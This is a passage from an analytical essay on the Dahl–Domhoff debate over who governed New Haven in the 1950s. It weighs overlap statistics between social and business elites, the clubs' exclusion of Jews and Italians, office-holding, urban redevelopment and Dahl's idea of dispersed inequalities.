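| Local directors and law partners in the network | 319 | 56% |
| Local residents on two or more boards | 91 | 80% |
| Directors of the First New Haven National Bank | 25 | 96% (24 men) |

These percentages imply that about 46 per cent of the men with a single position in the network were in a club, compared with 80 per cent of those on two or more boards. Domhoff says that the more central a man was in business, the more central he was in society. That holds for the step from one board to two, but the evidence is thin beyond that. Of the 25 men on three boards, 76 per cent were in a club, compared with about 90 per cent of the 15 on four or more, and a few individuals could account for that difference.

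Many of the men outside high society had minor places in the network. Domhoff found that 42 per cent of those who met none of his tests of upper-class standing were treasurers, managers and vice-presidents who sat only on their own employer's board. His data cannot show whether club members invited one another onto boards or successful directors found it easier to join clubs. But business leadership and social standing clearly went together on the big bank's board.

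### How much of the increase comes from a longer list

The rise from 10 per cent to 43 per cent does not by itself refute Dahl. Both figures describe the same 238 Economic Notables, and only the social list changed, growing from 231 families to about 1,350. A list nearly six times as long will include more business people even if it measures the same thing. If Domhoff had kept adding clubs until the list included every family in the county, the overlap would have been a meaningless 100 per cent.

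One way to allow for this is to compare each overlap with the overlap expected by chance between lists of that length. The table again assumes 100,000 adults and counts each family on a social list as one person.

| Social list | Business list | On both | Expected by chance | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's 231 families | Dahl's 238 Economic Notables | 24 | 0.55 | 44 |
| Domhoff's 1,350 club families | Dahl's 238 Economic Notables | about 102 | 3.2 | 32 |
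| Domhoff's 1,350 club families | Domhoff's 319 directors and partners | about 179 | 4.3 | 42 |

Relative to chance, the association between Dahl's Economic Notables and high society is somewhat weaker with the clubs than with the debutante balls. The share of the social elite who were Economic Notables is also lower, at 10.4 per cent of Dahl's families but only about 7.6 per cent of Domhoff's. A different guess about the population would change every multiple in the table by the same proportion, so the association would still be weaker with the clubs.

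This measure slightly disadvantages Domhoff because it has a lower ceiling for his data. If 1,350 of 100,000 adults were in the clubs, a group whose members all belonged would score only 74 times chance, whereas Dahl's shorter lists allowed much higher ratios. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. On Dahl's lists, the odds that an Economic Notable was also a Social Notable were about 54 times the odds for everyone else. If social standing is measured by the clubs instead of the balls, the figure is nearly the same, at about 59. Replacing Dahl's business list with Domhoff's own network raises it above 100.

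The longer social list therefore explains most of the jump from 10 per cent to 43 per cent. Domhoff's more important finding is that Dahl's list of Economic Notables combined two very different kinds of business people, a difference concealed by Dahl's average of 10 per cent. By Domhoff's count, 139 of the 238 Notables were local business people who also belonged to his network, and 70 per cent of them, or about 97, were in a club. Only about 102 of the full 238 were in a club, so only about five of the other 99 can have been.

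### Who belonged on the lists

Domhoff thinks many of the people on Dahl's lists should not have been there. Of the social list, he objects that some guests at the 1951 ball might have died or retired by 1958, and that others might have been friends and relatives from out of town. He adds that almost a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale administrators or professors, few of whom could be expected to be business leaders.

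He objects that twenty-two people on the business list qualified only because they were directors of two small commercial banks, one with assets of $12.9 million and the other with $3.5 million. He also counts thirty local property owners and small business people, such as car dealers and motel owners, and eight executives of companies with headquarters in other cities. Another fourteen would have been in Domhoff's network, but they had died or left their directorships by 1959.

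If Domhoff is right about all of this, both lists should be shorter. The 1951 guest list has disappeared, but if he and Dahl counted guests in the same way, it can have added only about 33 names to the 198 for the later years. Removing those 33 and a third of the 198 leaves about 132 Social Notables. Removing 74 people from the business list leaves 164 Economic Notables. The assumption most favourable to Domhoff is that all 24 shared names survive these cuts. They would then make up 18 per cent of the shorter social list and 15 per cent of the shorter business list. That overlap is about 110 times what chance would produce, so the corrections could strengthen the association a good deal, but more than four-fifths of the people on each list would still be missing from the other.

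Domhoff is right that the list should exclude people who had died and guests from out of town, whose presence at the ball is not evidence about New Haven's elite. He did not count the out-of-town guests, so their effect remains unknown.

Domhoff is right that the presence of Yale staff in the city's best society made a large overlap with business leaders unlikely. But if professors and university administrators really made up a third of that society, a person could reach high standing in New Haven without leading a business, which is the kind of thing Dahl's idea of dispersed inequality describes. Leaving them out because they were not business people would remove some of Dahl's best evidence.

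Yale did have links to business. According to Domhoff, eleven of its trustees, officers and present or retired professors were directors of thirteen local companies, and eight of them belonged to at least one of the three clubs he studied. Charles O'Hearn, assistant to the university's president, was a director of the First New Haven National Bank and a member of two clubs. Men like O'Hearn connected the university's leadership to the bankers, even if most professors had no such ties.

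Dahl's choice of bank directors is harder to defend. He included every director of every bank but not every director of a manufacturing company, and Domhoff says Dahl gave no reason for this. The director of a bank with $3.5 million in assets was a minor figure compared with the head of a large factory. Domhoff is less convincing about the property owners. He calls their holdings relatively small, which they were compared with a telephone company's, but anyone who qualified through property alone owned or shared in real estate worth about half a million dollars. A rich car dealer should be counted if the question is whether rich people had high social standing.

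### The exclusion of Jews and Italians

Many of the small bankers and property owners were Jewish or of Italian descent. Domhoff writes that the three clubs admitted no Jews and few Italian Americans, and that the white Protestants who ran them were openly prejudiced. Jewish and Italian American business people therefore had little or no chance of appearing on a list of Social Notables, however wealthy they were. In his view, Dahl reported little overlap between two groups when one refused to admit part of the other.

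This led to the angriest part of the dispute. In 1979, Dahl reviewed Domhoff's book on New Haven, *Who Really Rules?* (1978), in *Social Science Quarterly*. According to Domhoff, Dahl accused him of excluding Jews and Italians, when it was the city's social elite that had excluded them. Domhoff says that Dahl took the charge from a draft rebuttal by Nelson Polsby, and that Polsby changed the draft after reading Domhoff's criticisms but did not warn Dahl. Polsby published the revised version in 1980, in the second edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*.

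Domhoff is not a neutral witness to this exchange, since he calls Polsby a "hatchet man" for Dahl, but he seems to be right about the charge as he reports it. His rule for including people in the business network was based on shared directors, not ancestry. He also counted all 238 of Dahl's Economic Notables when he compared them with the clubs, which produced the figure of 43 per cent.

There is a better objection, similar to the one Domhoff rejects. If a Jewish banker could not join the Lawn Club, his money had not brought him social standing, and a researcher who wants to know how often wealth and standing went together has to count him. Leaving him out because the clubs would never have admitted him excludes people who had wealth without standing. Domhoff explains why the overlap between the two elites was low, but his explanation gives no reason to think it was higher.

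The low overlap does not reflect well on the city either, because part of what Dahl counted as dispersed inequality came from clubs that turned people away for their religion or ancestry. A landlord from an Italian family might have owned a great deal of property and, under Mayor Celentano, had a friend in city hall, but he would still have been unlikely to get into the Lawn Club. By Dahl's definition, this exclusion made inequality in New Haven less cumulative than in a city where the rich of every background mixed freely. Domhoff notes that such clubs slowly began to admit successful business people from these groups in the 1960s and 1970s. As they did, social prejudice declined, and wealth and social standing probably went together more often.

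### What depends on the boundary

Dahl and Domhoff could agree on every name and still disagree about how far New Haven's social and business elites overlapped, because they defined those elites differently. Dahl used a narrow social list and a broad business list and found an overlap of 10 per cent, while Domhoff used a broad social list and a network of directors and found 56 per cent. Which definitions are better depends on how social standing is meant to help a person in politics.

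Social standing might help through prestige, if voters and officials defer to the grandest families. In that case a short list of those families is the right one to use, and most of New Haven's business leaders were not on it. Social standing might also help through contact, because people who lunch at the same club can learn one another's plans and agree on what to ask of the mayor, even if they are not the grandest people in town. Club membership is a better guide to this kind of contact than invitations to the balls. Domhoff needs evidence of contact far more than of prestige, because he wants to show that the city's leading business people could act together.

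His evidence of contact is good for the men at the centre. Of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, 24 were in at least one club and at least thirteen in two. The evidence is weaker for the upper class as a whole. Only about 210 of the 1,350 club families were in more than one club, so a golfer at the Country Club might seldom have met a lawyer who lunched at the Graduate Club. The business network was also looser than it sounds. The bank had direct ties to 28 organisations, but many of the others were in the network only because they shared a director with one of these, or with a firm still further away. Even regular contact at a club shows only that members had a chance to agree.

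Who should count as the business elite also depends on the question. A test of whether wealth usually brought social standing in New Haven should include landlords and car dealers along with bankers, and in this wider group it often did not. If the question is whether the people in charge of the largest banks and companies had high standing, the relevant group is the men who sat on several boards, and four out of five of them belonged to a leading club. Domhoff's method does favour his conclusion to some extent, since men on several boards are well connected by definition and their club membership is not very surprising. But the elite theory was about these men rather than small business owners in general.

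Dahl's wider argument depends less on the outcome of this dispute than its intensity suggests. If all 238 Economic Notables had also been Social Notables, Dahl would have been wrong to treat New Haven's business leaders and its high society as separate groups. He could still have argued that inequality was dispersed, because neither money nor social standing gave these people the ex-plebes' popularity with voters. Domhoff's evidence weakens the claim that each resource had different leaders, but it doesn't affect the stronger part of Dahl's case, that wealth was separate from elected office.

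## How often notables held office or prevailed in decisions

A city has hundreds of posts besides the mayor's, and a seat on the right committee can carry more influence than a place among the aldermen. Dahl therefore counted how many Social and Economic Notables held posts in party politics, public education and urban redevelopment. He also looked for them among the decision leaders in these fields, and found few in either group. On page 72 of *Who Governs?* he concludes that the Economic Notables were "simply one of the many groups out of which individuals sporadically emerge" to influence officials, rather than a ruling group.

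His critics mostly accept the counts. They dispute whether a small number of appearances means a small amount of influence.

### Posts in politics, schools and redevelopment

The table shows Dahl's counts, with each group's percentage of the posts in each field. The multiples of chance, which are not Dahl's, are based on an assumed 100,000 adults, as before, with each family on the social list counted as one person.

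| Field | Posts | Social Notables | Multiple of chance | Economic Notables | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective and party office | nearly 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 1.7 | 6 (1.2%) | 5 |
| Public education | 131 | 2 (1.5%) | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Urban redevelopment | 435 | 24 (5.5%) | 24 | 48 (11%) | 46 |

Notables held less than 2 per cent of the elective and party posts, so they were not running the city by filling its offices, and the patricians' open monopoly of office was gone. Most of the posts that notables did hold were in redevelopment, which accounted for 24 of the Social Notables' 28 posts and 48 of the Economic Notables' 54.

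None of the 238 business leaders held any of the 131 school posts. Chance alone would have given a group that size about a third of one post, so the most likely result for a random group is also none. Dahl's figures show that business leaders did not dominate the school posts, but are not enough to establish that they were unusually scarce there.

The political offices need a different correction because, as Domhoff points out, both parties required their leaders to live in the city, while most notables lived in the suburbs. Only about a third lived in New Haven itself, so roughly 80 people on each list could have held these offices, and each group would be expected to hold about 0.4 of a post by chance. The Social Notables held two and the Economic Notables six. With numbers this small, one or two posts more or fewer would change the ratio of actual to expected posts a good deal. Still,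 although "six out of nearly 500" sounds low, the business leaders who were eligible for political office seem to have held it more often than their neighbours did.

### Under 6 per cent and 27 times chance

Social Notables held under 6 per cent of the redevelopment posts, and Dahl reckoned that this was about 27 times what chance would have given them. Both figures can be right because there were so few Social Notables to begin with. If they had taken posts no more often than anyone else, their expected number would have been:

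435 × 231 / 100,000 = 1.0

They held 24. (Dahl's slightly higher multiple follows if the Social Notables were 0.2 per cent of the population instead of 0.23.)

Domhoff applies the figure of 27 to social and economic notables together, but Dahl gives it only for the Social Notables. The Economic Notables had twice as many redevelopment posts with almost the same number of people, so their multiple is about twice as high. Domhoff also says that notables made up only 10 per cent of the participants, which is a little low, since the Economic Notables alone held 11 per cent of the posts. By combining the two groups, a habit Wolfinger complained of, Domhoff leaves out some of the best evidence for his own argument.

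If no one held two posts, one in five Economic Notables had a place in redevelopment, compared with about one in 260 other adults.

Which of these figures matters depends on how a post gives its holder influence. If committees settle things by voting, the share of seats matters, and a group with 11 per cent of them will lose whenever the rest combine. If a seat is useful mainly because its holder hears of plans early and can talk to the mayor about them, the comparison with other residents matters more, and the business leaders had an enormous advantage over them. Dahl wrote that almost anything said about the influence of the Economic Notables applied equally to half a dozen other groups. Party workers and school staff no doubt had even more posts in their own fields, but a group of 238 machinists picked at random would probably have had at most one redevelopment post between them.

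Dahl had a second reason to discount the redevelopment posts. Many of the notables sat on the Citizens Action Commission, the programme's official advisory body, and he concluded that it mostly approved whatever Mayor Lee put before it. He may well have been right, but steady approval could mean either that the members had no wish to resist the mayor or that he brought them only what he knew they would accept.

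### The fifty people who got their way

Dahl put more weight on decisions than on holding office. Between 1950 and 1959, fifty people successfully initiated or vetoed a policy in at least one of the three fields, and eight of them were Social Notables. Only two of the eight were among the top five leaders in any field, both in education.

Forty-two of the fifty people who got their way therefore came from outside the old debutante set, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high society ran the city. But chance would have put only about a tenth of one Social Notable among fifty people, so eight is roughly 70 times the expected figure, or 35 times if we allow two adults to each family. This is a higher multiple than the Social Notables had in any of the offices, so the office counts alone would lead us to underestimate their influence.

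The decision leaders also tended to stick to one field. Wrong describes party politicians, businessmen, civil servants and professional experts, each active in different areas and linked by the mayor. This supports Dahl's claim that New Haven had several sets of leaders. It is weaker evidence against business influence, because a business elite that cared about only one of the three fields would also turn up in only one.

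In *Power in New Haven*, a reassessment of Dahl's book in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Morriss (1972) questioned Dahl's test. Dahl had not defined a veto, and Morriss took him to mean that one person, or at least a minority, had stopped a measure from passing. Someone who can do that is undoubtedly powerful, but the natural counterpart of initiating a policy would be starting a successful campaign against one. A man who starts a petition that thousands sign and a banker who blocks a plan by refusing a loan have both helped to defeat a proposal, but in very different ways.

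Counting successful initiations has a similar problem. Morriss gives the example of Sidney Silverman, the British member of Parliament whose bill abolished hanging. The bill was heading for failure until the government rearranged the order of business so that it would pass. Silverman would count as a leader by Dahl's test because he initiated a successful bill, but he couldn't have got it through without ministers who had not initiated it. A list of successful initiators therefore mixes people who could get their way with people whose proposals happened to suit someone more powerful.

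Adding decisions together also assumes that they are comparable. Dahl wrote in 1957 that researchers could sometimes group "comparable" decisions, and that what made them comparable would depend on the subject. An eye-testing programme in the schools and the clearance of a whole neighbourhood are not obviously comparable. Someone who prevailed only in the second may have affected more lives than someone who prevailed in several decisions like the first.

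Given these objections, "eight of fifty" is a much less exact measurement than it appears. But they don't show that the notables had more power than Dahl thought, because better definitions might have removed some of the eight Social Notables from the list as easily as they added others.

The list is more informative about the people missing from it. On page 75 Dahl compares the notables with other groups, including the Black residents of Dixwell Avenue and the city's schoolteachers, and says that all of them sometimes got their way and sometimes did not. Morriss cites an earlier critic, C. T. Burtenshaw, who noticed that no decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 seemed to be Black. A social elite of 231 families supplied eight leaders over the decade, while the city's far more numerous Black residents, if Burtenshaw is right, supplied none for most of it. Dahl's evidence is reasonably good against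 the claim that notables ruled New Haven, but it is poor support for the idea that they were one group among many equals.

### Why notables stayed away

Dahl attributes the low numbers to the way the notables lived. Most lived outside the city, which kept them out of local elections and party work. Those who lived in New Haven often sent their children to private schools, and Dahl writes that their interest in the public ones was "ordinarily rather slight". Running a business also took up time they would have needed for politics.

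Dahl's critics accept nearly all of these facts but draw the opposite conclusion. For Dahl, the facts explain why wealthy people had so little direct influence on city government. Domhoff replies that they make two of the three issue-areas useless as tests of power. If business leaders didn't care who ran the eye-testing programme, we can't infer from their absence from that decision what would have happened if they had cared.

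The objection works well for much of what Dahl studied in education, since the president of a bank, for example, had little obvious reason to fight over how teachers were promoted. The eight decisions Dahl traced between 1953 and 1959 included eye testing, a programme on juvenile delinquency, new procedures for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries. In all but a few cases the people who prevailed were officially involved in the school system, above all Lee and the members he had appointed to the Board of Education.

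The Economic Notables cannot have been completely indifferent to the schools, because schools took between a quarter and a third of all city spending and the Notables owned or directed much of the property that the city taxed. Dahl says that business leaders' main concern with the schools was to control spending.

Domhoff argues that the business elite had the means to limit school spending. New Haven's school budget went through a Board of Finance, whose members the mayor appointed, overwhelmingly from the business community. The board recommended a tax rate, which the aldermen could raise but not lower, and prepared estimates for each department, which they could cut but not increase. The schools therefore could not spend more than the board's estimate. Domhoff concludes that Mayor Lee could do nothing for the schools without the business elite's approval.

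Dahl found no Economic Notables in his 131 education posts, so he must either have left the Board of Finance out of that count or found that the businessmen on it were too minor for his list. If he left the board out, his most striking number about education omits the body where business people had the most say.

But Domhoff overstates the board's power. The mayor appointed its members and could choose businessmen who shared his plans. Large property owners also seem unlikely to have designed a minimum tax rate for themselves. To show that business leaders controlled school spending, one would want a case in which Lee asked for money, the board refused and the refusal held. The rules Domhoff describes allowed such a refusal, but they don't show that one happened.

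Domhoff's argument about party nominations is weaker. He dismisses them as a mere procedure for choosing officeholders and says there is no evidence that a party's choice of nominee affected policy. Yet he also stresses that members of the Yale community, including a future dean of the law school, were important backers of Lee's successful campaign in 1953. If it made no difference who became mayor, their support did not matter either. His better point is that suburban business leaders could give money to a campaign and talk to the winner afterwards without appearing on a list of party officers.

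In 1971 Wolfinger defended Dahl against a more ambitious form of the objection. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued that powerful people may keep an awkward issue from coming up at all. Wolfinger thought researchers could not reliably study most of these "nondecisions". Every city leaves countless matters undecided, and two researchers could easily disagree about which ones somebody had suppressed and which nobody had wanted to raise.

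This difficulty should make us wary of anyone who claims to know what New Haven would have done if its bankers had been less powerful, but it doesn't refute Domhoff's case. A researcher can look up residence rules, the membership of a finance board and the minutes of a chamber of commerce. The minutes matter most, because they bear on the one issue-area that everybody agrees business leaders cared about.

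### Who wanted redevelopment first

Under the federal urban renewal programme, a city could buy and clear land that its leaders had defined as slums and resell it to developers, businesses or universities. In Dahl's account, New Haven's business leaders wanted similar redevelopment but could neither agree on a plan nor carry one out, even under a Republican mayor who was anxious to keep their support. Lee, a Democrat whom most of them had at first opposed, led the effort, and he had to bargain with everyone, including the notables, to carry it out.

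Dahl worked largely from interviews, many of them with Lee and his staff. Domhoff went through the records of the Chamber of Commerce, the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency, and found that business leaders had been working on redevelopment for more than a decade before Lee took office.

In 1943 Maurice Rotival, a visiting professor of planning at Yale, wrote a city plan that recommended reserving the Oak Street area, a low-income neighbourhood between the university and its medical school, for institutions. The next year Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, reported that this land was too valuable for its existing housing. He proposed dividing it among the business district, new highways, professional offices near the hospital, and homes for professional people and graduate students. When Congress passed the Housing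 Act of 1949, the Chamber of Commerce was among the first organisations in New Haven to call for a redevelopment agency. Dahl, relying on Lee, described the agency as a Democratic idea meant to embarrass the Republicans.

A committee of Yale trustees under Prescott Bush, then a partner in a Wall Street investment firm, reported in January 1950 that the university needed $80 million for ten years of growth and more housing for its medical students. In October 1951 the Redevelopment Agency met Yale officials to discuss Oak Street. According to Domhoff, the first renewal project, ten years after Orr's report, carried out Orr's recommendations exactly.

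This evidence shows that business leaders were interested before Lee encouraged them. It does less to undermine Dahl's claim that they couldn't get the programme through, since wanting something for ten years without getting it is little sign of power. Dahl attributed the delay to the high cost, the lack of a political process for agreeing on a plan, and officials who saw more risk than gain in pushing for one.

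Domhoff accepts the first reason and rejects the other two. Before anyone could clear Oak Street, the city had to relocate the food market in the same district, and that depended on the route of a new state turnpike. The turnpike was to run over land that army engineers had created while deepening the harbour, a job they finished in 1948. Congress did not make the renewal law workable until 1954. Connecticut's highest court had to rule that renewal was constitutional, and the state highway commission had to agree to pay for a connecting road that its officials thought unnecessary.

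If Domhoff is right about these obstacles, no mayor could have succeeded before 1954 either, so the business leaders' failure in those years doesn't show that they were weak. Nor would Lee's later success show that he was indispensable, because he took office just as the obstacles were coming down. The timing, which Dahl treated as good evidence for the mayor's leadership, would be rather weak evidence of who was stronger.

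The close match between Orr's report and the finished project is more useful evidence. Lee's programme gave downtown businesses and Yale most of what they had asked for in the 1940s, and it moved poor residents out to make room. Domhoff infers that Lee was "carrying water" for the businesses and Yale. But a mayor may also do what business leaders want because he agrees with them, or because federal rules leave him little choice. Morriss cites Charles Abrams, a writer on housing, who thought the federal law in practice encouraged cities to rebuild for business and expensive housing. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where Lee and the business leaders wanted different things.

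Some of the strongest evidence that the city depended on Yale comes from Dahl's own interview with the university's president, A. Whitney Griswold. A city could apply for federal help only if it could name a private buyer for the cleared land. Griswold said that without Yale's willingness to bid, the Oak Street project "would have died aborning", and he called the university's motive enlightened self-interest, since it badly needed housing. Dahl had judged Yale politically weak because its faculty was divided and its large untaxed holdings made its officials nervous about local hostility. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Yale could be timid in city politics and still be the one buyer that the city's first renewal project needed to succeed.

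Like Silverman's bill, redevelopment needed several parties, and each could plausibly claim that nothing would have happened without it. Business leaders and planners had the ideas early, Yale had the money to buy land, Washington paid for much of the clearance, and Lee's staff coordinated the work. Domhoff readily acknowledges the staff's role. He writes that the business leaders could not get the downtown landowners and shopkeepers to cooperate, that most of them ended up on the sidelines, and that by 1957 the mayor controlled the programme almost completely. Dahl began his research that year, when the business leaders' part was hardest to see.

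Domhoff also credits Yale, "almost entirely", with the size of New Haven's federal grants. By 1972 the city had received $1,018 per resident, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston, the next highest. Bush sat on the Senate's urban renewal committee while he was a Yale trustee, and this very likely helped. But he left the Senate in 1963, well before the end of the period these totals cover, and the totals don't show how much was due to him and how much to the skill of Lee's staff in writing applications, which was Dahl's explanation for the city's success.

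### The case against covert control

If notables rarely held office or appeared among the decision leaders, they could have ruled New Haven only by settling policy in private and having others carry it out. Dahl calls this covert integration by the Economic Notables, among whom he would have counted Yale's top officers. He discusses it in chapter 15 of *Who Governs?* as the first of five ways leaders in different fields might coordinate.

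Dahl rejected the idea of a covert ruling group on two grounds. First, none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for his study hinted that such a group existed, and several years of research turned up no clue leading to one. Second, scholars who claimed to have found covert rule by business leaders in other cities had found it without much trouble, so Dahl thought it very improbable that a similar group in New Haven could have escaped the notice of every informant.

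The other four patterns leave room for elected politicians, and Dahl found each of them in New Haven at some time. Before 1953 different leaders controlled different fields and mostly left one another alone. For a short time a loose alliance of chiefs negotiated policy among themselves. Lee then built what Dahl calls an executive-centred coalition, in which the other leaders depended on the mayor more than he depended on them. The two political parties fought each other throughout. Dahl thought it mattered a great deal whether a city had the first pattern or a coalition like Lee's. If officials only serve the rich, voters can expect little from elections, but an elected leader with his own sources of influence might use them for reform.

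His argument is persuasive against the idea that a secret committee ran everything, but one of the project's own interviews fits awkwardly with it. In a transcript that Domhoff obtained from Dahl, Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the Redevelopment Agency, said that nothing got done without the First New Haven National Bank, which he placed "at the top of the power structure". As an example, he said that the city generally meant to lease the land in the South Central project rather than sell it, but the bank would own its site because it wanted to. The interviewer noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

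One employee's opinion doesn't establish who ruled New Haven, and Grabino was unsure of his own explanation. He first attributed the bank's power to its control of investment money, then withdrew this and pointed to the men on its board. He said the bank's support was necessary, not that a cabal ran the city. Being necessary would give the bank a veto over redevelopment, which is much less power than control of the schools and the parties. But Dahl's method was supposed to find cases like the South Central site, where, by Grabino's account, the bank prevailed.

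The search for a secret group may also have drawn attention away from open influence. Griswold told Dahl that Lee and his chief aide, Edward Logue, had said in public "again and again" how much Oak Street owed to Yale's bid. The bank's directors and the Chamber of Commerce's campaign for a redevelopment agency were also on record. Dahl was right to reject the idea of covert rule. But a bank or a university could openly be indispensable to the mayor in redevelopment, and a count of posts and initiatives would record very little of that influence.

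## Why an advantage in one resource did not bring the others

The First New Haven National Bank may have had a veto over parts of redevelopment, but nobody has shown that it could choose the mayor or decide how the city promoted its teachers. Its directors had money, and nearly all had high social standing. Dahl spends much of the second half of *Who Governs?* explaining why advantages like theirs gave only limited influence.

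Dahl describes how political resources were distributed among the people of New Haven and gives reasons why an advantage in one did not easily bring an advantage in the others. His description fits the city fairly well, but his reasons are more doubtful, especially about how much it costs to buy publicity, votes or the goodwill of officials.

### Six characteristics of dispersed inequalities

On page 228 Dahl lists six characteristics of a system of dispersed inequalities. Here they are in paraphrase, with a New Haven case for each:

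1. Citizens have many different kinds of resources for influencing officials. Yale had the money to bid for cleared land, John Day Jackson had two newspapers, and Irish families had votes and a large share of the city's jobs.
2. With few exceptions, citizens hold these resources unequally. The fifty largest owners had nearly a third of the city's real property by value. The right to vote is the obvious exception.
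3. People who are best off in one resource are often badly off in many others. A bank director who lived in the suburbs could not vote for mayor at all.
4. No single resource dominates the others in all key decisions, or even in most of them. Jackson's papers were conservative and had little sympathy for public spending, but Mayor Lee won re-election three times in the 1950s while running a very expensive programme.
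5. With some exceptions, a resource works in some issue-areas or decisions and not in others. The bank's money helped it to own its redevelopment site, but would have been little use in a dispute over eye tests for schoolchildren.
6. Hardly anyone lacks resources altogether, and no group of more than a few people does. When a developer planned to put up metal houses in a working-class district, neighbours with little money organized against him and won.

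Even if nearly everyone has some resource, many people may still have little influence. In the cumulative version of the invented town, Doyle has 5 per cent of each resource and is badly outmatched in all of them. Black residents of New Haven could vote in the 1950s, but for most of the decade none of the city's decision leaders seem to have been Black.

In *Neo-Pluralism*, Manley sums up noncumulative inequality as the view that most people have some resources and that no single asset, such as money, confers excessive power. The first half is true of Doyle in either version of the town, so whether inequality there is noncumulative depends almost entirely on the second half. That half depends on what a resource can achieve, which can't be learned from a list of who owns what.

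Dahl's evidence that no resource dominates most key decisions comes from three issue-areas, and a different choice might have changed the result. Petras complains that Dahl studied only matters that government officials decide, and so left out jobs, incomes and economic growth, which most people care about more than party nominations. If Dahl had treated employment as an issue-area, ownership of the large firms would probably have been the dominant resource. He could reply that he was asking who governed the city, and that no city government decided such things. But then his claim applies only to decisions of local government.

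### What the notables had and what they lacked

In chapter 6 Dahl weighs the notables' political strengths and weaknesses. Their strengths were considerable. They had money and credit, they could hire and invest, and many had the standing and business experience to make officials listen.

There were only 238 Economic Notables, and they had far fewer votes than that in city elections because many lived outside the city. They also disagreed with one another. Redevelopment offered some large firms well-placed land on favourable terms, but Petras quotes Dahl as saying that it hurt "a handful of small businessmen". A department store that wanted its neighbours' buildings cleared had no common business interest with a shopkeeper who rented one of them.

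Many business leaders also preferred to describe themselves as non-political. As *Who Governs?* records, some feared that taking a public position would cost them money. The risk was real for anyone who sold to the public, since a shop needs customers from both parties. Here a lead in one resource actually made it harder to gain another, because a prosperous retailer had more trade to lose by campaigning than a lawyer or undertaker did. (An undertaker in an Italian neighbourhood might even gain business from being well known in politics.)

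Dahl adds that people deferred to business leaders mainly on business. A banker's opinion about the interest on a city bond carries weight because he knows more about it than most aldermen do. He is no better qualified than an ordinary parent to say how reading should be taught, and perhaps less qualified if he sends his children to private school. The resource here is authority, which depends on other people believing that he has a right to be heard on a particular subject, so he can't simply transfer it to another subject as he could transfer money to another account.

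The leaders' helpers, whom Dahl calls subleaders, also differed from field to field. Those in party politics resembled the voters, while those in redevelopment differed greatly from them in income, education and neighbourhood. Few people were active in more than one field.

But a mayor could put the prestige of business leaders to political use. The Citizens Action Commission and its committees had over four hundred members, and Lee used them to present redevelopment as a project that all respectable New Haven supported. Bankers who could not have won an election helped make an elected politician's programme acceptable to voters. Dahl is right that Lee was generally in charge of this exchange, but business standing still had political value when someone with electoral support wanted to use it.

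### Small homeowners and the property tax

Voting gives large groups influence, and the property tax shows how they could benefit financially. Dahl reports that New Haven's assessors generally valued small houses at a lower share of their market price than they did large business properties. Since everyone paid the same rate on the assessed value, this shifted part of the tax from homeowners to firms.

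Suppose a town has a hundred houses worth $12,000 each and one factory worth as much as all of them together, $1.2 million. The tax is 4 per cent of assessed value. If the assessor values everything at half its market price, each homeowner pays $240 a year and the factory pays $24,000. If he values the houses at 40 per cent and the factory at 60 per cent, each homeowner pays $192 and the factory pays $28,800. The town collects the same amount, but a hundred families save $48 each and the factory pays $4,800 more.

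The factory's president could hire a better tax lawyer than any of the homeowners could. But the homeowners have perhaps two hundred votes between them, and the president has one if he lives in town. A mayor who ordered equal tax assessments would please the president and annoy the homeowners.

This is among Dahl's best examples because large property owners certainly cared about their taxes, but it is not conclusive. Assessors may undervalue houses out of habit, by leaving old valuations in place as prices rise. A profitable corporation could also deduct property tax from its federal taxable income, then taxed at 52 per cent, so an extra $4,800 cost it only about $2,300. Business leaders may have tolerated a cost of this size even if they could have prevented a larger one. Stronger evidence that votes defeated wealth would be a case in which the large owners demanded equal assessments and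 officials refused.

The tax rate is weaker evidence for either side, because homeowners and business leaders both wanted to keep it low. Dahl writes that a group is more likely to get its way if its aims suit elected leaders and fit widespread beliefs in the city. By this account, notables will often win when they agree with most voters, so a researcher who counts such victories learns very little about their power.

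### How officials anticipate voters

Homeowners could keep their low assessments without protesting at city hall, because a politician who expected them to punish a change at the next election would leave the assessments alone. This is how most citizens get the indirect influence that Dahl credits them with.

Leaders learn what voters want mostly from elections. Dahl thought the results of 1945 and 1955 had great indirect influence because leaders took them to show that voters preferred certain policies or would at least accept them. But voters could not express a view on each policy separately. Someone who liked redevelopment but disliked Lee's school board appointments had only one vote for mayor to express both opinions, and Lee had to guess what it meant.

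In chapter 12 Dahl draws two curves to show how direct and indirect influence might spread across the city. He says they illustrate his argument and are not based on measurements, so they cannot show how much the average voter's anticipated displeasure mattered compared with a bank's.

Dahl also writes that leaders have a great deal of indirect influence on one another, because each considers what the others will accept. The same anticipation that protects a homeowner could therefore protect a banker much more effectively. If Lee avoided proposals that the First New Haven National Bank would refuse to finance, Dahl's list of vetoes would not show it. Since Dahl relies on anticipation to explain how citizens who do nothing can still have influence, he can't treat the notables' inactivity as good evidence that they had little.

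Even a politician who thinks constantly about elections can also ignore some people at little electoral risk. Petras quotes Dahl as writing that redevelopment directly hurt "several hundred slum dwellers". Even if all of them had voted against Lee, the voters who liked the idea of a rebuilt downtown would have greatly outnumbered them. Majorities restrain the wealthy in Dahl's account, but they offer less protection to a small, poor group that stands in the way of something popular.

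### Resources that people leave unused

Most people in New Haven used very little of their potential political influence. Dahl calls the gap between the resources people have and the resources they use "slack". The ordinary citizen, whom he calls *homo civicus*, spends his energy on work, family and leisure and turns to politics only when it threatens something he cares about. *Homo politicus*, who is rare, uses his resources for politics year after year.

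Slack explains why a person's potential influence can differ greatly from their actual influence. In Dahl's account, actual influence depends on how many resources people have, what share of them they use and how skilfully they use them. Suppose a merchant has 1,000 units of resources and uses 2 per cent of them in a dispute, while a neighbourhood has 100 units and uses half. The neighbourhood brings 50 units to the dispute and the merchant 20. If they are equally skilful, the neighbourhood should win, although the merchant has ten times its resources.

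The proposal to build metal houses in the Hill, a working-class area with many Italian families, came in 1953, an election year. People who had rarely taken part in politics formed an association, pressured the mayor and aldermen, and stopped the development. Most of them then went back to their private lives.

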